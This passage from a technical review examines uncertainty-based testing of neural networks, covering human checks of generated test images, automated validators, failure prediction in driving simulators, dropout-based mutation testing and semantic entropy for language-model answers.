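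A score that detects ambiguity well is a poor fitness signal for a tester who wants real errors, because a search that raises it will favour images with no single correct label. Weiss and colleagues nevertheless recommend that prioritisation methods put ambiguous inputs near the top for testing and near the bottom for choosing training data. They reason that more training can't remove errors on ambiguous inputs, but a product still has to handle such inputs sensibly. For example, if an ultrasound image doesn't contain enough information to rule out cancer, the system should report a probability so that the patient can decide on further tests. Checking that it does so tests the whole product, whereas counting the image as a misclassification would reveal little about the classifier.

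Using the classifier's uncertainty to filter out doubtful images wouldn't solve the problem, since it would also remove clear images that are hard for the classifier. Weiss and colleagues raise a related objection to an earlier set of ambiguous digits. Its images were selected with methods for predicting misclassification, so using the set to evaluate such methods would be circular.

### Human judgements of five generators

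Riccio and Tonella carried out a large study of whether generated images are valid and keep their labels. They tested five generators, which change images in different ways:

- *DeepXplore* changes the brightness or covers parts of an image with patches.
- *DLFuzz* adds faint noise to the pixels.
- *SINVAD* varies the latent code of a generative model.
- Feature Perturbations changes the features that a generative model computes in its first layers.
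- *DeepJanus* redraws a digit as a set of curves and moves their control points.

Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. All but *DeepJanus*, which can't handle ImageNet, also produced 20 for ImageNet. Every image was supposed to show a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had two of them judge each image. For digits, they chose a number from 0 to 9 or said that the image showed no digit. Each survey included an obvious image to catch people who weren't paying attention.

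| Dataset | Generator | Valid | Label kept | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | *DeepXplore* | 81% | 92% | 69 of 100 |
| MNIST | *DLFuzz* | 100% | 99% | 98 of 100 |
| MNIST | *SINVAD* | 100% | 58% | 56 of 100 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 50 of 100 |
| MNIST | *DeepJanus* | 100% | 93% | 89 of 100 |
| SVHN | *DeepXplore* | 77% | 79% | 41 of 100 |
| SVHN | *DLFuzz* | 96% | 50% | 35 of 100 |
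| SVHN | *SINVAD* | 90% | 9% | 6 of 100 |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 28 of 100 |
| SVHN | *DeepJanus* | 61% | 9% | 4 of 100 |
| ImageNet | *DeepXplore* | 90% | 94% | 17 of 20 |
| ImageNet | *DLFuzz* | 100% | 95% | 19 of 20 |
| ImageNet | *SINVAD* | 60% | 83% | 5 of 20 |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 20 of 20 |

The validity rates leave out images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity. These made up about a quarter or more of the SVHN images from every generator, so the percentages are higher than a tester would get. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, shows how many of all the generated images were valid and kept their label.

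Wrong labels were more common than unrecognisable images. Among the MNIST and SVHN images on which the assessors agreed, 89 were invalid, while 279 were valid but had not kept their label. *SINVAD*'s house numbers are an extreme case, because they looked real but in most of them the 5 had become another digit. The study doesn't separate images that had clearly become another digit from those that could be read either way.

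*DLFuzz* did best on MNIST because it barely changes the image, but this also limits it to testing slight variations of existing images. The two generators based on generative models produce more novel images, but their digits often no longer matched the intended label. Riccio and Tonella suggest that *SINVAD* did worse than Feature Perturbations partly because it lets the generative model's internal values go outside the range seen in training.

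*DeepJanus* searches for images near the classifier's boundary, yet it kept 93% of the labels on MNIST. Searching near the boundary can therefore preserve labels if the generator represents the images well. *DeepJanus* represents images as curves, which suit handwritten strokes but turned photographs of house numbers into black-and-white outlines. Only 9% of the valid house-number images kept their label.

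None of the five generators maximised dropout uncertainty, so the study doesn't show how much maximising it would add to these problems. The study also used only one class per task, and other digits may be easier or harder to change by accident.

### Automated checks of validity

Checking images by hand takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, which use variational autoencoders trained on the same data as the classifier. If the autoencoder can't rebuild an image accurately, the validator rejects the image as invalid.

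On average, the validators agreed with people on 78% of the images. A program that accepted every image would have done better on the digits, because most of the images were valid. It would have agreed with people on 96% of the MNIST images and 81% of the SVHN images, compared with 83% and 76% for *SelfOracle*, the better validator. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including the six that people had found invalid.

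The validators check whether an input resembles the training data, not whether people can recognise it. *DAIV* rejected 59 of the 99 *DLFuzz* digits that people had accepted, because of faint noise in the black background. On ImageNet, the autoencoders could rebuild the textures and edges of almost any picture, even when people saw no real object in it.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPNAQQAL*, trained a validator on human judgements instead. They retrained the last layers of an existing image classifier to predict whether people would call an image valid. The validator agreed with people on 98% of the MNIST images and 86% of the SVHN images. Of the seven validators tested, only this one did better on both datasets than accepting every image. GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model given a written definition of validity, agreed with people on 78% of the MNIST images and 75% of the SVHN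 images, though newer models may do better.

The advantage of *DEEPNAQQAL* mostly disappeared on images from a generator missing from its training data. Averaged over the five generators, its accuracy was then 96% on MNIST and 82% on SVHN, compared with 96% and 81% for accepting every image. A tester with a new generator would therefore probably need to collect human judgements of its images first. None of the seven validators checks whether the label is right, and wrong labels were more common than invalid images among the digits.

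### Newer generators

Better generative models produce more convincing photographs, but the label can still be wrong. Maryam and colleagues had 364 people judge images from their 2024 comparison of variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. They used the same genetic algorithm with every model and 100 starting points per task. The table shows how many disagreements people confirmed as real errors when the search started with the larger of two noise levels.

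| Task | Variational autoencoder | Generative adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Diffusion models found the most real errors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the fewest on the two datasets of digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model had trouble producing MNIST digits because its original training images were in colour. On ImageNet, people accepted 82 of the 87 diffusion images for the teddy bear task as valid, but only 46 of them as teddy bears.

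Starting with a tenth of the noise sometimes made the labels more reliable. With the diffusion model, confirmed errors rose from 4 of 95 to 15 of 66 on SVHN, and from 63 of 73 to 65 of 71 for pizzas. But starting with less noise can also leave the tester with almost nothing to check. On MNIST, the search with the variational autoencoder found only four disagreements in total at the lower setting.

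This search used the label-based margin as its fitness instead of uncertainty. Its 36% for MNIST digits from the variational autoencoder is still close to the 31% from Byun and colleagues' 2020 dropout search, although the classifiers and generators differ. The margin search stops at the first disagreement, often just past the boundary, where images are likely to be doubtful whichever fitness the search uses. Replacing dropout with the margin saves computation, but people still have to check the images.

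Keeping latent codes close to the average is another way to improve validity. Merabishvili and colleagues tested this with a generative adversarial network by replacing each code $w$ with

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

where $\bar w$ is the average code. At $\psi = 1$ the code stays as it is, and smaller values pull it towards the average, which makes images more realistic but less varied. For each setting, two people judged 25 images that had changed the classifier's prediction. On MNIST, they accepted 11 of the 25 without the adjustment, 20 at $\psi = 0.6$ and 17 at $\psi = 0.5$. On CIFAR-10, they accepted 13 without it and 17 at $\psi = 0.6$, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On Fashion-MNIST, they accepted 23 without it, which left little room for improvement.

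These assessors saw the intended class and answered yes or no when asked if the image was a valid example of it. An image can pass this test more easily than one where assessors choose the class from a list, because someone who is told that an ambiguous image is a 7 may well accept it.

Merabishvili and colleagues also lowered $\psi$ separately for each starting code until the image passed an automatic screen. On MNIST, people checked 25 images from this adaptive version and found 15 valid, compared with 20 of 25 at a fixed $\psi$ of 0.6. The adaptive version therefore needed slightly more checking, at 1.7 images for each valid one instead of 1.25, but it saved computation by using only 161 starting codes instead of 455. Merabishvili and colleagues conclude from the number of starting codes that the adaptive version takes the least human effort, but trying more codes adds computing time,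 not human checking.

### What a tester has to check by hand

Some recent work still counts disagreements between the network and the label as errors without a human check. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) altered test images with effects such as fog, rain and motion blur, and counted every altered image that the network misclassified as a "corner case". They did not strictly limit the size of the change, because they wanted to include weather and lighting effects that alter the whole image. Retraining on these images raised accuracy on other altered images by 78 percentage points on average. However, the altered images used for training and for measuring accuracy all kept the labels of the original images. If people couldn't classify some of them, for example because of fog, part of the gain may come from the network learning to give those images the expected label.

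To confirm a misclassification, someone has to look at the image, decide whether it belongs to the task and choose a class without seeing the intended label or the prediction. One person can usually spot a scrawl or an obviously wrong label, but finding ambiguous images takes several people. Suppose an image is labeled 7, but half of people would read it as a 7 and half as a 1. Two assessors will agree on a class half the time, and both will confirm the label a quarter of the time. Five assessors will all agree only one time in 16.

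Checking only disagreements means people check fewer images, but it misses some errors. If the generator's label is wrong and the classifier makes the same mistake, they agree, and nobody looks at the image. To estimate how often this happens, a tester has to check a random sample of the agreements too.

The effort needed to confirm each error depends mainly on how many false disagreements people must check. With two assessors per image, *DLFuzz* needed about two judgements for each real error on MNIST, while *SINVAD* needed 33 on SVHN. The diffusion model in the 2024 comparison needed 2.3 for pizzas and 48 for house numbers. People in the 2020 experiments took roughly two seconds to check each image, and at that speed 33 judgements take just over a minute. If each judgement instead took a medical specialist a minute, confirming one error would take more than half an hour.

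## Evidence from driving simulators and language models

A driving simulator can automatically record when a car leaves the road, which avoids much of the checking that generated images require. A steering network outputs an angle for each camera image instead of choosing between classes, and a slightly wrong angle does no harm if the next ones correct it. In simulations, dropout uncertainty rises before most failures, but it also rises in many places where the car continues safely.

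### Warnings before a simulated car leaves the road

In 2018, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, proposed alerting the operator of a self-driving car when the steering network's uncertainty passes a threshold. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested such warnings on 265 failures in a simulator. A failure meant that the car left the track. The failures came from three sets of drives:

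- Extreme conditions, such as snow at night, for a network trained only on sunny days.
- Milder rain, fog and snow.
- Sunny weather, but with deliberately faulty versions of the network.

For each image, they measured the variance of the steering angle across dropout runs or across the networks of an ensemble, and kept the highest score in each one-second window. They set the warning threshold so that nearly all scores from normal driving in sunny weather would fall below it. They then checked for a warning one, two and three seconds before each failure. At 30 miles per hour, the car travelled about 40 metres in three seconds, which earlier research had found was enough to avoid the failure.

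The table averages the results over the three sets of drives and the three warning times. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by a failure. *SelfOracle*, the autoencoder-based validator, measures only how unusual the image is.

| Predictor | Failures detected | Precision | $F_3$ | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 76 | 13.6 ms |
| Dropout, 128 runs | 88% | 36% | 74 | 46.9 ms |
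| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 90 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 94 | 17.7 ms |
| *SelfOracle* | 79% | 60% | 75 | 12.8 ms |

Dropout detected nearly as many failures as the ensembles, but it gave about 1.7 false warnings for every correct one. The ensemble of five gave about 0.3. The $F_3$ score partly hides this difference because it favours detection. With precision $P$ and a share $R$ of failures detected, it is

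$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}$$

A predictor that catches every failure but is wrong in four of five warnings still gets 0.71, or 71 on the table's scale.

Detection rates were also lower further ahead of the failure. Dropout with 32 runs caught 98% of failures one second ahead and 83% three seconds ahead, while the ensemble of five caught 100% and 84%. Some of the late warnings may therefore occur because the car is already drifting and its view of the road is from an unusual angle. Such warnings would be useful to a safety monitor, but less useful to a tester trying to find out what made the car drift.

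Grewal and colleagues write in their abstract that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms. This was true of the ensemble of five on the faulty networks, where its precision was 100%. In extreme weather its precision was 42%, so more than half of its warnings were false. Dropout's precision was 63% on the faulty networks and 22% in extreme weather.

It is unclear which drives these false alarms came from. Grewal and colleagues write in one place that they counted them in normal driving, and in another that they measured precision in anomalous conditions. The low precision fits the second description better, since the thresholds should produce very few warnings on sunny drives. If so, many false alarms were warnings in fog or snow where the car did not fail. A human supervisor might still welcome such warnings, but they would not help a tester find failures.

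### Dropout settings and the comparison with ensembles

Grewal and colleagues tried dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.35 and between 2 and 128 runs per image. The three best settings all used the lowest rate, with 32, 64 and 128 runs. Going beyond 32 runs did not improve the score, so sampling error does not explain the false alarms. Networks with a dropout rate above 0.40 could not complete a lap, so a tester can add only limited randomness to this network without damaging the driving.

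Each run took roughly 0.4 to 0.5 milliseconds with either method, but the ensemble was faster overall because it needed five runs instead of 32.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Grewal and colleagues chose the best settings and thresholds on the same failures they used to report results, so all the reported scores are probably somewhat too high. They also used drives recorded for earlier research, but the uncertainty scores required newly trained networks, so the network used to measure uncertainty was apparently not the one that had driven off the road. On the drives with faulty networks, a high score may mean that the view was unusual for the new network, not that the faulty one was uncertain.

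Ensembles do not always give better uncertainty estimates for continuous outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares ensembles with dropout on networks that predict the results of simulated crashes. An ensemble of ten made smaller errors, 2.89% on average compared with 4.50% for dropout, but it underestimated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two. Dropout with a learned rate gave ranges that covered the true values and needed a tenth as much training. This result doesn't contradict the driving study, because ranking depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores.

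*Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification-Based Misbehavior Predictors for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to produce driving cases in which uncertainty is misleading. Like *KuK* for image classifiers, it produces cases that are uncertain but correct and cases that are certain but incorrect. The paper tests dropout predictors with three settings in seven simulations. The predictors did well on the original cases, but the uncertain, correct ones lowered the $F_3$ score by 18 points.

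Since $F_3$ gives little weight to false alarms, a drop of that size requires many of them. If a predictor keeps detecting 95% of failures, its score falls from 90 to 72 only when its precision falls from about 61% to 23%. As with *KuK*'s images, the result doesn't show how often such cases occur in practice.

### Rewarding cars for confusing their neighbours

A scenario search could use a driving network's uncertainty as its objective, moving other cars around until the network under test no longer knows what to do. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, did something close to this, though to train a network instead of testing one. Their simulated traffic has up to 32 cars, all controlled by copies of the same network. Half of them simply try to reach their goals safely. The other half also get a reward for raising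 the uncertainty of the three nearest cars:

$$R = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \big(U_j(t) - U_j(t-1)\big)$$

The uncertainty $U_j$, computed from five dropout runs, is the mutual information of the car's choice among 91 combinations of steering and acceleration plus the standard deviation of the network's estimates of how well the drive will go. Marvi and colleagues reward the change in uncertainty because rewarding its level would let a car collect reward simply by staying near others that were already uncertain. If a neighbour's uncertainty rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and falls back to 0.2, the rewards of 0.3 and −0.3 (before the division by three) cancel, so a brief rise adds almost nothing to the total reward.

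After training, about 113,000 drives were sorted by uncertainty. The car collided, left the road or failed to finish in 1.01% of drives in the lowest tenth, compared with 14.96% in the highest tenth. The three failure rates add up to about 3.6% across all drives, so the highest tenth contained roughly 40% of the failures. A tester who examined only those drives would find failures about four times as often as by picking drives at random, but 85% of the drives examined would contain no failure. The sorting used uncertainty from whole drives, so some of it may have arisen after a drive had already gone wrong.

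Training against the confusing cars raised the main success score from 99.29% to 99.41% on familiar traffic and from 78.03% to 82.39% on a dataset the network had not trained on. Dropout alone lowered the score on familiar traffic to 98.50%, so the gain came from the confusing cars. However, the collision rate on familiar traffic rose from 1.92% to 2.25%.

Marvi and colleagues define success as reaching the goal without a collision, but report 99.12% success and a 9.53% collision rate on one dataset. These figures can't both be true of the same set of drives, so the scores should be read with some caution. They also did not compare their reward with one that directly rewards collisions, or count how many failures the confusing cars caused per simulated hour. Their results support using uncertainty to find useful training situations, but don't show whether it finds failures efficiently.

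*Towards robust autonomous driving systems through adversarial test set generation* (Unal, Catak and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reported a similar benefit for single inputs. Retraining on highly uncertain inputs generated from recorded driving data raised accuracy by more than 12%. *SPHINX* (2026) builds new driving scenarios from scenes in which the car has already failed. It combines the entropy of the driving network's output with two other signals to pick out the critical moments, so uncertainty helps to explain a failure that another method has already found.

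### Searching for predicted failure instead

If a simulator can check for failures, a model can learn from past results to predict them, and the search can maximise predicted failure instead of uncertainty. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for three simulated tasks: parking a car, keeping a humanoid robot upright and driving along a road. It uses the log of an agent's training to learn how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond. For each proposed test, it plays out several imagined episodes and averages the predicted chance of failure. It runs only the most promising tests in the real simulator.

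The program also uses dropout, with one fixed mask for each imagined episode, but it averages the predictions and does not use their variance. Suppose all ten imagined episodes of one test end in a crash, and five of ten do for another. The average is 1 for the first test and 0.5 for the second, so *DreamTest* ranks the first higher. The variance is zero for the first and at its maximum for the second, so a search that maximizes uncertainty would rank the second higher, even though it is less likely to fail.

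With the same number of simulator runs, the best versions of *DreamTest* found 29%, 22% and 79% more new failures on the three tasks than the best existing combination of failure predictor and search. None of these figures is a comparison with a search guided by model uncertainty.

Xu and colleagues also found that a simulator's records can go out of date, because the training log includes failures from when the agent was still learning. When they repeated 4,547 parking tests with the finished agent, 71 tests recorded as failures passed and 20 recorded as passes failed, and the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. Automatic labels can replace human assessors only if they describe the system under test.

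### Dropout as a source of faulty robot software

In *UAMTERS*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used dropout to evaluate a set of tests instead of individual inputs. Their method is a form of mutation analysis, in which a tester makes many altered versions of a program, called mutants, and checks how many the tests distinguish from the original. *UAMTERS* makes mutants of a neural network by switching on dropout at rates from 0.10 to 0.50. A second kind of mutant drops blocks of neighbouring units, which disturbs image features more than dropping scattered ones.

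They applied it to eight object detectors from three robots, which remove stickers from laptops, take laptops apart or recognise faces. An object detector draws boxes around objects and names them, so a mutant can miss an object, report one that isn't there or move a box. The traditional score counts a mutant as detected if its output differs reliably from the original detector's on at least one image. For one face detector, this score was 1.000 on all three sets of test images, because every mutant's output differed in this way on at least one image in each set.

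Lu and colleagues instead counted the share of detected objects that the mutants missed. On the same face detector, the share was 0.499 for images with one to three faces, 0.320 for four to nine faces and 0.192 for ten or more. The new scores distinguish between test sets that get the same traditional score. Lu and colleagues also measured how much a mutant's uncertainty differs from the original's. The original gives the same output every time, so its variation ratio is zero and this score equals the mutant's variation ratio.

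It is less clear that a high score means a better test set. *UAMTERS* first removes every test that the original network fails, so the score depends on how easily dropout makes correct predictions wrong. Correct but uncertain predictions raise the score, although they expose no error in the original network. *UAMTERS* also had to insert dropout layers into already trained networks, so a high score may mean only that those networks perform badly when units are missing.

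Most of the scores rise with the dropout rate, often with a rank correlation close to 1. This confirms that stronger dropout changes the output more, but almost any reasonable measure of change would also rise. It would be more informative to check whether test sets with higher scores find more real faults.

### Sampling answers from a language model

A language model usually writes an answer by drawing each word or part of a word in turn from a probability distribution, so asking the same question ten times can give ten different answers without dropout. This is the main reason repeated sampling has largely replaced dropout masks. Many large models are also trained without dropout, and users of commercial models usually can't change the network's internals.

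Unlike dropout runs, sampled answers all come from the same weights, so their spread reflects the probabilities in the model's output, like the entropy of a single softmax output for an image. This spread can't be split into average entropy and mutual information, because that requires several versions of the model. It also depends on the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more or less probable. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so the answers are normally identical even if other words were almost as probable.

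Counting different answers as text would exaggerate the uncertainty. "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are three texts with one meaning. Semantic entropy corrects this by grouping the answers before measuring their spread:

1. Ask the question several times and collect the answers.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model can judge this.
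3. Compute the share $q_k$ of answers in each group $k$.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

If ten answers use ten different wordings but all mean Paris, the entropy of the texts is 2.303 and the semantic entropy is 0. If six mean Paris, three Lyon and one Marseille, the semantic entropy is 0.898. Some versions of the method weight each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting answers equally.

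Semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. This can happen when a common misconception in the training data makes a false answer very probable. Suppose all samples agree for 20% of a model's wrong answers and 60% of its correct ones. These answers tie at a score of zero, and AUROC counts each tie between a wrong and a correct answer as half. Even if every other wrong answer scores higher than every correct one, AUROC can't exceed 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86.

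The opposite problem occurs with questions that have many good answers. A model asked several times to name a French city may answer Paris, Lyon and Marseille, which gives high semantic entropy even though every answer is right. A fixed list of factual questions can exclude such cases. A search that generates new questions and keeps those with the highest semantic entropy will tend to produce vague ones, much as a search for uncertain digits produces images that look partly like a 4 and partly like a 9.

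Sampling also takes a lot of computation for each candidate question. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 further judgements. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each group usually takes far fewer. The tester still needs the correct answer to find out whether the model was wrong.
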